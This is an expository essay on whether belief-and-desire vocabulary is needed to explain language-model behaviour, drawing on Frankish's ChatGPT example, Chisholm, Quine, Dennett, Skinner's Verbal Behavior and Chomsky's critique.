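# Whether intentional vocabulary is needed to explain and predict language-model behaviour

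## What intentional vocabulary is, and what it would mean to need it

Intentional vocabulary consists of words, such as "believes", "wants", "expects" and "intends", that describe a system by what its states are about. People routinely use these words to explain and predict one another's behaviour, for example by saying that someone took an umbrella because she believed it would rain and wanted to stay dry. Many people now talk in the same way about large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Psychologists and philosophers argued through much of the twentieth century over whether a science of human behaviour could do without these words, and a similar argument has now begun about language models.

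An exchange in Keith Frankish's *What are large language models doing?* (2024) illustrates the disagreement. Frankish asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, about the French novelist Honoré de Balzac. ChatGPT answered that Balzac married Ewelina Hańska in Berdychiv, Ukraine. Frankish then asked about the same fact in other ways. ChatGPT answered that Balzac was not in Rome on his wedding day, and that his bride was in Berdychiv that day. Frankish also described an imaginary Sally, whose favourite writer is Balzac and who hopes to see the town where he married. Asked which town that was, ChatGPT again answered Berdychiv.

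An intentional description of what happened, close to Frankish's own, is that ChatGPT believed that Balzac married in Berdychiv and wanted to play what Frankish calls the chat game, in which the player's only task is to give cooperative replies to incoming text. On this description, it also believed that naming Berdychiv was a good move at that point in the game.

Telling the story without those words takes longer, because it requires explaining how developers make a language model. The model is a very large network of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability for each token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Developers run the network on vast quantities of human writing, and after each prediction they adjust the weights slightly so that the token that actually came next would have had a higher probability. Human testers then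 judge the model's answers, and the developers use this feedback to adjust the weights again so that answers of the preferred kind become more likely. To produce a reply, the software repeatedly picks a token using the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network on the longer text. The weights stay fixed during an ordinary conversation. A chatbot's replies can reflect earlier messages because the software feeds the conversation so far, up to some limit, back into the network at every turn.

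The second description is that the network received the question about Sally, preceded by all the earlier questions and answers, and its trained weights gave a high probability to the tokens that spell "Berdychiv". This description is accurate and mentions no beliefs or wants. But nobody who had only this description could have predicted that the reply would contain "Berdychiv" and not "Kyiv" without carrying out the network's arithmetic. The intentional description seems to allow that prediction without the arithmetic. People disagree about whether it really does, and whether a less loaded description could do the same.

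### Being about something, and failing the replacement test

Intentionality, in the philosophical sense, is the property of being about something, and has little to do with doing things on purpose. The philosopher Franz Brentano revived the term from medieval Latin in 1874 to describe how mental states point at something. Roderick Chisholm's *Perceiving* (1957) gives the example of Diogenes, who could have looked for an honest man even if there had been no honest men, but could not have sat in his tub if there had been no tub. Looking for, believing and hoping can all have an object that does not exist. When the content of a state fits naturally into a "that" clause (she believes that it will rain), philosophers call the state a propositional attitude.

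Intensionality, with an s, is a property of sentences. A true sentence that names something is intensional if replacing the name with another name or description of the same thing can make the sentence false. Otherwise, it is extensional.

In *Intentional Behaviorism Revisited*, Gordon Foxall (2008) borrows an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Oedipus married Jocasta without knowing that she was his mother. "Oedipus married Jocasta" is true, and so is "Oedipus married his mother". "Oedipus intentionally married Jocasta" is also true, but "Oedipus intentionally married his mother" is false, because "intentionally" brings in how Oedipus conceived of what he was doing.

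Foxall comments that nobody can put this into extensional terms without adding information. It can easily be put into other intentional terms, by talking about what Oedipus thought or wanted. An extensional record of the wedding, however detailed, would be equally true whichever description of the bride it used. It would leave out what explains his horror on learning who she was, since nothing about the wedding itself changed that day.

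The two properties are worth distinguishing, though for a while philosophers more or less treated them as one, using intensional sentences as the mark of intentional states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* collects reasons for caution. Romain Gary, the French novelist, also published as Ajar, so anyone who saw Gary saw Ajar, whether or not they knew it. A report of seeing can therefore pass the replacement test, although seeing is arguably directed at an object just as believing is. Conversely, statements of natural law can fail a version of the test without mentioning a mind: if it is a law that all Ps are Q, and everything that is Q also happens to be R, it does not follow that it is a law that all Ps are R. The test is therefore decent at detecting intentional vocabulary but poor at detecting minds. When "ChatGPT believes that Balzac married in Berdychiv" fails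 it, we learn what sort of sentence we have used, but next to nothing about ChatGPT.

### Chisholm's thesis and Quine's two conclusions

Chisholm called sentences of this kind "intentional", with a t, and gave two further marks for identifying them. He held that we never need them to describe what is merely physical, but that to describe believing, wanting or perceiving we must either use them or bring in special terms that we need for nothing else. He included the clause about special terms because you could otherwise avoid saying that a man takes something to be a deer by saying that his "perceptual environment" is "deer-inclusive", which only rewords the intentional sentence.

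His example on the physical side is a cash register. Someone may well say that it knows that 7 and 5 are 12. We can easily replace that sentence, without losing anything, by saying that if you press the keys marked 7 and 5, the register produces a slip marked 12.

With people, the rewording keeps failing. Suppose Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within twenty-five minutes. A behaviourist might try to define this as a bodily state that would be satisfied if he met her or disrupted if he didn't. But Jones might meet his aunt and take her for somebody else, and then the state would not be satisfied. We could add that he must take her to be his aunt, but "take" is one of the words we were trying to define away. Or he might go to the railway station believing it to be the bus terminal, and be surprised to find her there. Ruling out either case means mentioning what Jones believes.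 Chisholm found similar problems with several other definitions. He acknowledged that somebody might yet carry out the reduction, since these failures did not prove it impossible, but he thought there was some justification for the thesis until somebody did.

W. V. Quine, the Harvard logician, agreed with Chisholm about translation. In *Word and Object* (1960), he wrote that this could be taken to show either that intentional idioms are indispensable and require an independent science of intention, or, as he himself concluded, that they are baseless and such a science would be empty.

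Quine's reason was that reporting a belief requires imagination. If you quote a man's exact words, you are reporting a physical event, almost as you might report a bird call. If you report what he believes, you imagine yourself in his position and say what would come naturally to you there, in your own language. Quine thought this was closer to acting than to measuring. Worse, it assumes that one of our sentences correctly matches his state of mind, and Quine had argued earlier in the book that several incompatible translations may fit everything a speaker is disposed to say and do equally well. If there is no fact about which translation is right, a belief report taken at face value implies a fact that doesn't exist.

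Quine's ban on intentional idioms was limited. He said that he would not give them up in daily life and did not think them dispensable in practice. He would also tolerate them where the aim was only to clear up a verbal puzzle or make a deduction easier. The ban applied to the notation in which science states what there fundamentally is, where he allowed only the physical make-up and behaviour of organisms. His friend B. F. Skinner was also hostile to mental explanations, but he had a different aim. According to Sander Verhaegh's *The Behaviorisms of Skinner and Quine*, Skinner wanted to predict and control what people say, while Quine wanted to show how utterances can be significant without there being things called meanings.

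Many philosophers since have found the choice between the two conclusions too stark. The eliminative materialists did follow Quine, and deny outright that beliefs and desires exist. Others tried to show that purely physical things can have intentionality. Fred Dretske started from the fact that an instrument's state carries information about whatever it varies with by law, and Ruth Millikan from the fact that a biological organ has a function it can fail to perform. Daniel Dennett took a more practical approach, which is the one that comes up most often in discussions of language models.

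### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) starts with someone playing chess against a computer. Suppose she has left her queen where the computer's bishop can take it without loss, and she wants to predict the computer's next move.

A chess player facing a computer could predict its next move by taking what Dennett calls the physical stance, working out from the laws of physics how the machine's electrical state will evolve until it produces a move. This would work in principle but waste an enormous amount of time. She could instead take the design stance and follow the program's instructions by hand to find the move the computer will make if nothing breaks. Or she could take the intentional stance, credit the computer with information about where the pieces are and with the goal of winning, and ask what the most rational move would be. She would then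 see at once that she is about to lose her queen.

Predictions from the design stance fail when a component burns out, because they assume that every part does what it is for. Only the physical stance could have foreseen that fault. Predictions from the intentional stance also assume that the design is good, so they fail when a program is badly written. Dennett himself says that this makes intentional predictions the riskiest of the three. He defends them because they mostly come true anyway, and because no other kind of prediction was manageable for the best chess computers of 1971, which were already too complex for their own designers to follow from the design stance.

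Dennett argued in 1971 that we needn't worry about whether a chess computer really believes that the queen is undefended, because we calculate what it will do in the same way whether we ascribe to it beliefs, belief-analogues or "Intentional whatnots". He later adopted interpretationism, the view that a system is a believer in the full sense if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably across many cases. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) applies a test in the spirit of this view. Representationalists disagree with it, because they think a belief has to be an internal state with the right content that helps to cause the behaviour. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks, finds no strong evidence that these systems genuinely have the intentionality that people attribute to them. This is compatible with the claim in *Difficulties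 with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that the intentional stance is "often pragmatically helpful" with the same systems, since intentional vocabulary can be useful even if it isn't literally true.

### What "needed" can mean

Much of the trouble in this debate comes from the word "needed", which can mean at least three things. The first is Chisholm's thesis that intentional sentences are untranslatable, meaning that no extensional sentence has the same content. The second is that the vocabulary is predictively needed, so that without it nobody could in practice predict some behaviour as well. The third is that it is explanatorily needed, so that without it some regularity in behaviour would go unexplained, even for someone who could predict every instance.

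Even if intentional vocabulary can't be translated into other terms, it doesn't follow that we need it for explanation or prediction, though people easily make that inference. When a gambler at a roulette table says that red is due, he means that the wheel owes him a red. No sentence of probability theory means that, because the theory has no concept of debt. Yet his claim doesn't help predict or explain where the ball lands. The mathematician replaces it with something that works better, without ever translating it. Quine thought much the same about the place of belief in a finished science. A rival to the intentional description of a chatbot therefore has to explain and predict whatever "believes" helped us explain and predict, but it need not capture the word's meaning.

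Intentional vocabulary can also be needed for prediction without being needed for explanation, or the reverse. Dennett bets that if you ask a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred will say thirty-five. He makes this safe bet from the intentional stance: they know the answer and want to get it right. But the bet would be just as safe with any Martians we could talk to, so we learn nothing from its success about how mathematicians in particular multiply. Dennett therefore calls intentional theory "vacuous as psychology", because it presupposes the intelligence that psychology is supposed to explain. He compares using it to taking out a loan that has to be repaid later by finding a mechanism. His verdict may be a little too sweeping. If one of the mathematicians believes that the answer is thirty-six, that belief does seem to explain why he writes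 thirty-six on three different forms, whatever goes on in his neurons.

Foxall grants that Skinner's kind of behaviourism predicts and influences behaviour successfully, but says it leaves some things unexplained, such as why a person's behaviour is consistent from one situation to the next. He concedes that behaviourists won't see this as a gap, because for them, finding the conditions that let you predict and control behaviour is the same as explaining it. So the disagreement over whether explanation requires intentional vocabulary is partly about what counts as an explanation, and experiments won't settle that part.

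Frankish uses an exchange with ChatGPT to make the case that intentional vocabulary is needed for prediction. He thinks no one could have predicted the replies without attributing to the model the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv. The physical stance, he argues, is hopeless with billions of weights, and from the design stance you can predict only that the reply will be appropriate, not what it will be. He compares this to a model that works in a language you don't know. You could still predict that its answers would be suitable, but you would have no idea what they were.

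The comparison shows less than he wants it to. With the foreign model, you lack an understanding of the questions. Someone who understands them, knows where Balzac married, and knows that developers train these systems to answer correctly could have predicted "Berdychiv" every time without ascribing any beliefs. Ascribing beliefs becomes useful when the system is wrong, because then you have to predict its answers from what it takes the facts to be.

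Frankish ran several trials with slightly different questions, and in one of them ChatGPT placed the wedding in Paris. Anyone who predicted its answer from the facts would have been wrong. Someone who ascribed to it the belief that Balzac married in Paris would expect it to send Sally to Paris too, though Frankish does not report whether it did. The same prediction can be made without mentioning belief, because the word "Paris" was by then part of the text that the software fed back in, and a network that has learned from human writing will tend to continue a text consistently.

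The two answers also make it unclear what holds the belief. The same model answered Berdychiv in one conversation and Paris in another, so it is hard to say which it believed. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues more generally that a change of context easily alters what a language model seems to believe, which can make it harder to ascribe beliefs to a model than to a person or an animal. One solution is to ascribe the belief to an instance, meaning the weights together with the particular text they are processing. There were then two believers, each of them consistent. This keeps the intentional description but limits it to a single conversation. A description in terms of probabilities avoids the problem: Berdychiv was likely, Paris was less likely but possible, and on one occasion the software selected Paris.

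## Skinner's account of a request and a report without beliefs

A small child might say "water" because she is thirsty, because she sees a puddle, because her father just said it, because she is reading it from a page, or because she is completing "Jack and Jill went up the hill to fetch a pail of". In *Verbal Behavior*, Skinner (1957) treated these as five different units of behaviour because they have different causes, although most people would say that she uses the same word with the same meaning every time. Skinner, an American psychologist who drew his principles largely from experiments on animals, wanted to explain speech by causes that an observer could find and change, without citing what the speaker believed, wanted or intended.

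Skinner objected that the usual explanations come too easily. When people say that a remark is confusing because the idea behind it is unclear, they have inspected only the remark, and have given the idea whatever properties would explain the remark. If you ask them for the idea itself, they restate the remark in other words. Skinner called such an idea an explanatory fiction, and thought it harmful because it made people stop looking for causes.

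The objection is strong against an idea invented to explain a single remark, but weaker when what we infer from the remark lets us predict other behaviour. If a woman says that the tap water isn't safe, we expect her to boil it, buy bottles and warn her guests, none of which restates what she said. Skinner could answer that her remark and these actions have a common cause in her past, such as a notice from the water company. He may be right, but we can usually predict the actions without knowing about the notice.

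Skinner aimed to predict and control what people say, but *Verbal Behavior* largely leaves that to future work. He calls the book "an exercise in interpretation". It applies principles from the laboratory to familiar facts about talking and includes very few experiments on talking itself.

### The terms from the laboratory

An operant is a kind of behaviour that acts on the surroundings and becomes more or less likely depending on what follows it. A response is a single instance of that behaviour. Reinforcement happens when a consequence, such as food for a hungry pigeon, makes further responses of the same kind more likely. If the consequence stops, the behaviour weakens, which psychologists call extinction. An experimenter can also build up behaviour that an animal has never shown. Skinner explains that to get a pigeon to walk in a figure of eight, the experimenter first feeds it for any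 movement, then only for turning clockwise, then only for whole circles. The experimenter then does the same for anticlockwise circles, and finally waits for the pigeon to combine the two.

In Skinner's three-term contingency, a given response usually brings a given consequence in a given situation. Suppose a child has learned to say "candy". When she is alone, the word gets her nothing, and she is unlikely to say it. She is more likely to say it when someone who has given her candy before comes in, and more likely still when that person takes some out of his pocket. Her response is under stimulus control, meaning that its probability depends on what is present.

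Skinner did not use words as his unit because the same word can have different causes. "Fast" has one cause when the speaker could as easily have said "speedy", and another when he could have said "fixed". An operant includes a link to a cause, so these two responses are different operants.

Skinner calls behaviour verbal when other people supply its reinforcement. When a thirsty man walks to a drinking fountain, simple geometry explains why he ends up closer to it. If he asks for a glass of water instead, the shape of the sound doesn't explain why water arrives, because someone has to hear him and fetch it. Pointing, writing a note and clapping for a servant are verbal for the same reason.

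### Five ways to say "water"

The thirsty child's "water" is a mand, a term Skinner coined from "command" and "demand". A mand is a verbal operant reinforced by a characteristic consequence, in this case getting water. Its likelihood therefore depends on how long the speaker has gone without that consequence, or on something unpleasant that the consequence would end. We can make the child's mand more likely by giving her salty food, letting her run about or heating the room, and less likely by giving her plenty to drink. We would ordinarily add that the salt makes her thirsty and that she wants water. Skinner leaves the thirst out because we can change it only through things like salt and drink, and he thought it simpler to talk about those directly.

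The two descriptions don't always lead to the same prediction. Skinner imagines a man who has put out fires with water but has only ever asked for water when thirsty. Now his wastebasket catches fire. If we say that he wants the fire out and believes that a shout will bring water, we expect him to shout. Skinner says that we can't be sure until we test it, because it depends on whether drinking and putting out fires have enough in common, such as the sight of water, for the man's history with one to affect his behaviour in the other. The intentional description makes the bolder prediction and probably the better one, since most of us would bet that he shouts.

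A child who says "water" when she sees a puddle needn't be thirsty, and nobody brings her a drink. Her response is a tact, a verbal operant whose likelihood depends on a present object or event that is not itself a word. Listeners reinforce tacts in many ways, or with what Skinner calls a generalised reinforcer, of which approval is the most common. A smile or "that's right" has come before food, play, comfort and much else, so it works whatever the child lacks. What she says therefore depends on the puddle rather than on any particular lack. Her father can learn something about her from her mand, and something about the path ahead from her tact.

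When a child repeats her father's "water", her response is echoic, meaning that it is prompted by a word she has heard and sounds like that word. Skinner denied that this requires an instinct to imitate, because a child can't know just from hearing a sound which muscles to move to produce it. He quotes a scene from Samuel Butler's novel *The Way of All Flesh* in which a small boy keeps saying "tum" for "come". His father repeatedly gives him the right word, then drags him off to punish him.

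Reading "water" aloud is textual behaviour, in which the response depends on written marks that don't resemble it. Finishing the line about Jack and Jill is intraverbal behaviour, in which other words prompt the response but don't match it in form. A child can finish the line correctly without knowing what a pail is. Of the five classes, intraverbal behaviour is the closest to what a language model does when it continues a text.

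Nobody can tell an utterance's class from its sound alone, and its causes often combine, as when a thirsty child sees a jug. Adults also disguise their mands, because listeners tire of them. "I'm thirsty" has the form of a report. "May I have some water?" seems to be a request only for a yes, but a listener who says "yes" and stays in his chair reveals that it was a mand for water.

### How a child learns to ask, and then to report

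Learning to ask starts with babbling. Parents cannot make a baby produce a particular sound the way a lemon drop makes her salivate, so they have to wait for it. Suppose she has had nothing to drink for some hours and happens to say something a little like "wa", and her mother brings water. She is then more likely to make the sound the next time she has gone without water. Her parents respond to almost any sound at first, and later only to closer approximations to "water", as the experimenter did with the pigeon. Since the sound brings nothing when she is alone, she comes to make it mostly when someone can hear.

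The mother's behaviour also needs explaining, because a mand mainly benefits the speaker. In Skinner's example, a hungry man at a meal says "Bread, please" to his companion. His request creates an occasion on which passing the bread will be reinforced. The bread reinforces his asking, and his "Thank you" reinforces the passing. Skinner thought that each person's behaviour supplies the conditions that explain the other's, so the explanation doesn't need an idea that passes between them.

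The child's parents can teach her to report by starting from her echoic responses, so they don't have to wait for her to make the right sound. Her father points to a puddle and says "water", she repeats it, and he smiles. After several such occasions, he points and asks what it is. She now says "water" without hearing it first, because a puddle was there each time the word earned approval. She may then call a polished floor "water". Nobody approves, so she becomes less likely to say it when something is merely shiny, and her response gradually comes to depend on the properties her community cares about. The explanation does not mention her understanding that the word stands for water.

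On Skinner's account, what we would call the meaning of a word lies in the conditions in which people say it and the consequences that saying it has had, so studying its sound alone would not reveal it. Skinner replaces reference with the control that a kind of object exerts over a response.

Skinner writes that intention "may be reduced to contingencies of reinforcement". When we say that a man asks in order to get water, the water he got by asking in the past can cause him to ask, but the water he is going to get can't, since it hasn't arrived and may never arrive. Skinner also separates requests from commands without mentioning what the speaker has in mind. "Hands up!" is a command because the listener complies to escape a threat, whereas the diner makes a request because the companion was already willing to pass the bread.

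Skinner shows how this changes ordinary description by rewriting a passage about infants. In the original, a baby makes a long "m" as a sign that it wants something, but doesn't use the sound consciously until it sees that adults come and find out what it wants. In Skinner's version, the baby makes the sound in certain states of deprivation or discomfort, and the sound becomes verbal only once people respond by supplying whatever ends that state. His version is easier to test, because we can check whether the adults' responses have changed how often and how loudly the baby makes the sound. It drops the claim that the baby *sees that* adults come, which is a loss only if the baby's noticing has some effect beyond that of the adults' coming.

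Skinner's account is weakest when a speaker makes a request that has never been reinforced. Skinner accepts that someone who has successfully asked for bread and butter may then ask for jam, even though he has never obtained jam by asking. He says the speaker seems to create the new mand "on the analogy of old ones", using a word that he already has in some other role. This is plausible, but it doesn't specify which analogies a speaker will follow. If we say that he wants jam and knows what it is called, we can predict the request. Noam Chomsky criticised this kind of looseness, among other things, in a famous hostile review of 1959.

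### Words for pain, and "I think"

A father and child can both see a puddle, but only the child can feel her toothache, so it is hard to see how anyone else could approve of "it hurts" on the right occasions. Skinner accepted that people have private experiences. He treated an ache as a stimulus like any other, except that only one person is in contact with it. In a 1992 foreword to the book, the psychologist Jack Michael contrasts him on this point with behaviourists who kept such events out of science because nobody else could check them. Skinner had explained in a 1945 article how a community could still teach words for such stimuli.

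Parents can teach a child words for private events by relying on public events that usually accompany them. When she falls and scrapes her knee, they say "that hurts", and she has both the scrape and the pain when she repeats it. They can also rely on what she does, such as crying or holding her jaw. She will carry over some words from public things that share a property with the private one, which is presumably how pains come to be called sharp or dull. She may also learn a word for her own visible movements and keep using it when they have become too slight for others to see. Eventually the private stimulus alone is enough for her to report a toothache that nobody else would have guessed she had.

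The parents will sometimes guess wrongly, so Skinner expected people to use words for private events less precisely than words for puddles. We are therefore not perfect authorities on our own inner lives, since we can report only what others managed to teach us to report.

Now suppose the child is older and says, "I think there's water in the jug." She has heard something slosh but hasn't looked. In Skinner's terms, "there's water in the jug" is the primary response and "I think" is an autoclitic, which is further verbal behaviour that depends on the primary response or its causes and alters its effect on the listener. The sloshing only weakly supports a statement about water. If she had looked, she might have said "I see" instead. On this analysis, "I think" is a learned response to that weak support and not a report of a belief, and her father has learned to check the jug when he hears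 it.

This account is convincing for "I think" used as a hedge, but it can't cover every use of "think". The child may also say "Dad thinks there's water in the jug" just after she has emptied it, and then she isn't qualifying a statement of her own about water. Skinner could treat her sentence as a tact of how her father is behaving, but he would then need to describe that behaviour without using "thinks" or a substitute for it. Chisholm thought nobody had managed this for Jones and his aunt.

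Skinner handles grammar with autoclitics too. On his account, words such as "not" and "some", plural endings and word order all act on responses the speaker is already inclined to make. A child who has learned "the boy's shoe" and "the boy's hat" has a frame, "the boy's ...", and can put "bicycle" into it the first time the boy owns one. This explains how she could say something she has never heard, but it explains much less about long sentences, in which one frame has to fit inside another.

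### Whether learning to ask teaches a child to report

If asking and reporting are separate operants with separate histories, a child who has learned to use a phrase to ask for something might be unable to use it to report something. This would be odd on the ordinary view, since a child who knows what the phrase means should be able to do both.

Lamarre and Holland (1985), in *The functional independence of mands and tacts*, tested this with the phrases "on the left" and "on the right". Petursdottir, Carr and Michael (2005) describe the experiment in *Emergence of Mands and Tacts of Novel Objects among Preschool Children*. Nine typically developing children aged three to five took part. Some first learned the phrases as mands, telling the experimenter where to put an object, and others as tacts, saying where an object was. The experimenters then tested each child on the use they had not been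 taught, without rewarding any answers.

Some children never got the untaught use right, others did so only a few times, and all of them needed direct teaching in both uses. The experimenters then swapped the two phrases, so that "left" meant right, and retrained each child in only one of the uses. Most of the children kept to the old convention in the other use. These children asked by one convention and reported by another, which makes it hard to say what they believed "left" to mean.

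Petursdottir and colleagues point out a weakness in the experiment. A mand requires a reason to want the thing asked for, and it is unclear why a child would care whether an object went on the left. If the children had no preference, they may only have learned to answer the experimenter's question, which is an intraverbal rather than a mand.

Later studies suggest that motivation does matter. Wallace, Iwata and Hanley (2006), in *Establishment of Mands Following Tact Training as a Function of Reinforcer Strength*, taught three people with developmental disabilities to name the items they liked most and least. All three then asked for their favourite item by name but rarely asked for their least favourite. Davis, Kahng and Coryat (2012), in *Manipulating Motivating Operations to Facilitate the Emergence of Mands for a Child*, suggest that earlier findings disagreed because the experimenters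 had not controlled how much the learners wanted the items. The test procedure can matter too. Egan and Barnes-Holmes taught sets of adjectives as mands and found that learners used them as tacts when the experimenters changed what came before the response, but not under the standard procedure.

Petursdottir and colleagues taught five children, aged between two and a half and nearly three and a half at the start, to assemble a foam cube and a wooden puzzle. Each puzzle had four pieces with invented names such as "wak" and "meep". In mand training, the experimenter handed over three pieces, kept the fourth out of sight and asked, "What do you need?" This gave the child a definite reason to ask for the missing piece, and she received it if she named it correctly. If she named a piece she already had, she got that one back. In tact training, the experimenter held up a piece, asked, "What is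 this?" and rewarded the right name with praise and a sticker. Four of the children learned one set of names each way, and the fifth had only tact training.

All four children who learned names by asking could later name those pieces on sight, although one of them failed completely in the first test. Learning to name pieces led less reliably to asking for them. After their first tact training, two of the five children asked for nothing by name, and a third began to only after repeated tests. The other two asked for some pieces correctly but never got all four names right in one session. One possible reason is that the children sometimes repeated a name to themselves when the missing piece arrived, so they said the word while looking at the object, much as in tact training. Tact training doesn't include a similar moment when the child needs the piece.

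These results don't refute Skinner, who had noticed that practised speakers move easily between asking and reporting. Petursdottir and colleagues count at least four reasons he gave for this, including that parents may reinforce one use as if it were the other. But the experiments are also a weak test of his theory, because he could have accepted either outcome.

The ordinary view has its own difficulty with a girl the experimenters call Olivia. She had learned to name all four pieces of the cube, and when one was missing she said, "I need another piece." Asked which one, she still gave no name. If we say that she knew what the piece was called and wanted it, we would naturally predict that she would ask for it by name. Perhaps she couldn't recall the name of something she couldn't see. If so, "she knows what it is called" covers two abilities, naming a piece in view and recalling the name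 of a missing one, and a child can have the first without the second. Skinner's distinction between mands and tacts led researchers to look for this gap.

### In what sense the account is extensional

Ullin Place, a British philosopher who had earlier worked as a psychologist, made the best-known attempt to explain what Skinner gained by avoiding intentional words. In *Skinner's Verbal Behavior I*, Place (1981) describes Skinner's book as an attempt to develop a language for discussing talk without using intensional sentences. On Place's reading, Skinner accepted that behaviour is directed at goals and explained this by past consequences. He rejected only the intensional sentences we ordinarily use to describe it.

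A history of reinforcement seems to pass the replacement test. Suppose saying "water" has often brought a child a drink from the blue jug, and the jug was a wedding present. Then saying "water" has often brought her a drink from a wedding present. The statement that she believes there is water in the blue jug would fail the test.

Place thought the usual behaviourist arguments against belief were weak. To the argument that science should never go beyond what we can observe, he replied that this would also forbid predictions about the future. His own argument was based on why belief reports fail the replacement test, which he explained by treating them as a form of indirect quotation. On this view, to say that Jones believes something is to give the gist of what Jones would say if somebody asked him and he had no reason to lie. When we explain an action by a belief, we are explaining what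 someone does by what he would say. Place did not object to this when the person is a competent adult speaker who would in fact say it, and whose readiness to say it is causally connected with what he does.

Explaining behaviour by beliefs runs into trouble when the behaviour is speech itself. Suppose we say that a child calls puddles "water" because she believes that "water" is the word for that stuff. If having the belief requires being able to say so, we have explained a simple verbal skill by a more advanced one. Place calls such explanations viciously circular. He similarly argues that nobody could learn a first language from rules of grammar, because they would already need to know the language to understand the rules.

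Place also considered leaving the matter to brain science. The molecular structure of glass explains why glass is brittle, but an explanation of why a particular window broke should mention the stone that hit it. Similarly, the brain's mechanisms may explain how people can speak at all, but an explanation of a particular remark should cite the speaker's habits and circumstances. He concluded that we need a vocabulary that describes whole speakers without presupposing language, and Skinner's was the only candidate he could see.

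In a note added in 1999, Place withdrew his claim that Skinner had turned intensional language into extensional language, and he no longer thought that anyone could. The psychologist Jay Moore had pointed out to him that Skinner's basic terms cover possible cases as well as actual ones. A stimulus class includes future stimuli that would have the same effect, and a response class includes responses the speaker has not yet made.

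Suppose that every clear liquid a child has seen was water, and that all the water she has seen was clear. A list of the past occasions on which she said "water" will be equally accurate whether we write "in the presence of water" or "in the presence of clear liquid". But "her response is under the control of water" and "her response is under the control of clear liquid" lead to different predictions about what she will say when shown a glass of vinegar. Skinner's record of what has happened is therefore extensional, but his claims about what controls a response are not. This need not be much of a problem for him, since statements of natural law can also fail to be extensional.

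Place kept the claim that belief reports are quotations, and with it the charge of circularity. The charge depends on that claim, which looks doubtful for creatures that can't talk. A baby who lifts a cloth to get a cup she saw go under it seems to believe the cup is there, although she couldn't say so. Place thought it a mistake to ascribe beliefs to animals and very young children. If he was wrong, a child might have beliefs before she has words, and those beliefs could help explain how she learns words. Even if he was right, his argument rules out beliefs only from a general account of how people come to speak. He accepted that for most practical purposes we can still explain and predict what a particular speaker says by citing what she believes and wants.

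## The objection that Skinner's account relies on beliefs without saying so

Skinner's best-known critics thought he had kept beliefs and wants in his account under other names. When he writes that a sight controls a remark, or that a consequence reinforces it, we may understand him only because we silently fill in what the speaker noticed, meant or hoped for. If so, his account can't show that intentional vocabulary is unnecessary, because it relies on that vocabulary.

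### What someone might say about a painting

Noam Chomsky made this objection in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (Chomsky, 1959). He argued that Skinner oversimplified the connection between what reaches an organism and what it then does, and underestimated the speaker's contribution. Chomsky did not object to Skinner working only from what an observer can record. Without independent evidence about the brain, he wrote, anyone who studies the causes of behaviour has nothing else to work from.

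Chomsky granted that Skinner's terms are clear enough in the laboratory. When a rat learns to press a bar for food pellets only while a light is flashing, the experimenter knows beforehand which event is the stimulus and which is the response, and can count the presses. He asked what the terms mean when Skinner applies them to people talking.

Suppose someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch". According to Skinner, subtle properties of the painting control the response. But the viewer might instead have said that the painting was hideous or hanging too low, or asked whether his companion remembered last summer's camping trip. Chomsky thought Skinner could only say that a different property of the painting controlled each remark. An object has as many properties as we have ways of describing it, so we can always find one that fits, but only after the viewer has spoken. "We identify the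 stimulus when we hear the response," Chomsky wrote. The stimulus then becomes whatever the viewer had in mind, rather than something in the room that an observer could check in advance.

Chomsky argued that Skinner's terms cover almost no speech if we read them literally, in roughly the sense they have for the rat. For example, Chomsky had often used the words "Eisenhower" and "Moscow", although neither the president nor the city had ever been there to stimulate him. The terms can cover all speech only if we read them loosely, so that "controls" means something like "refers to" and "is reinforced by" means something like "wants". Chomsky thought that Skinner was then no more scientific than the people he criticised, and usually less clear.

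Skinner's examples of reinforcement are the most damaging to his account. He wrote that an author may be reinforced by readers centuries later, and that a scientist may find it reinforcing to publish a result that upsets a rival's theory. Chomsky observed that in passages like these, the reinforcer need not reach the person or even exist, as long as the person imagines it or hopes for it. A food pellet, by contrast, has to reach the rat to make it press the bar more often.

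Skinner treated belief similarly. His basic measure of a response was its strength, meaning its probability, and he counted a speaker's speed and energy among the signs of it. He described confirming a scientific statement as adding to its probability. Chomsky remarked that, taken literally, this would let us confirm a theory by pointing machine guns at crowds told to shout it. Skinner presumably meant that evidence from geology and genetics gives people better reason to believe in evolution. That claim is sensible, but it uses the word "believe", which he was trying to avoid.

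The account of requests has the same weakness. When someone says "Pass the salt", we could at least ask how long he has gone without salt. When someone says "Let me fix it", it is much harder to say what he has gone without. Each of us has always gone without countless things for hours, so we can usually learn which of them matters only from the request itself. Chomsky also rejected Skinner's claim that requests differ from commands in why the listener complies. An utterance can be a command even if everybody ignores it, just as it can be advice even if following it would be a mistake. The difference seems to lie in what the speaker was trying to do.

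In 1967, Chomsky wrote that he knew of no attempt to answer his review. The psychologist Kenneth MacCorquodale published an answer in 1970. He argued that *Verbal Behavior* offers the hypothesis that the processes psychologists already know from the laboratory also produce speech. On this reading, Skinner means "stimulus" and "reinforcement" literally throughout, and claims that a viewer is related to a painting as a laboratory rat is to a light, though nobody has measured the relation. That claim may be false, but it doesn't implicitly refer to what the viewer had in mind.

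MacCorquodale also thought that Chomsky had often attacked views Skinner didn't hold, and he was partly right. Chomsky devotes a long passage to experiments against the theory that reinforcement works by reducing a drive such as hunger, though he mentions that Skinner rejects that theory. Some of the experiments are still a problem for Skinner. For example, monkeys learned to tell objects apart when their only reward was looking out of a window for half a minute. Skinner could call the view a reinforcer, but if the only evidence for that is that the monkeys learned, calling it one doesn't explain why they learned. It would explain more if experimenters first found that monkeys would pull a lever to see the view, and then used the view to teach them something else.

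MacCorquodale's reply answers the charge of mere paraphrase, at least in some cases. If "is reinforced by water" only meant "wants water", the two descriptions would always lead us to expect the same behaviour. But they led to different expectations about the man whose wastebasket caught fire, and about the children who could name a puzzle piece but didn't ask for it by name. So when Skinner specifies a history of reinforcement, he adds information that talk of wanting leaves out.

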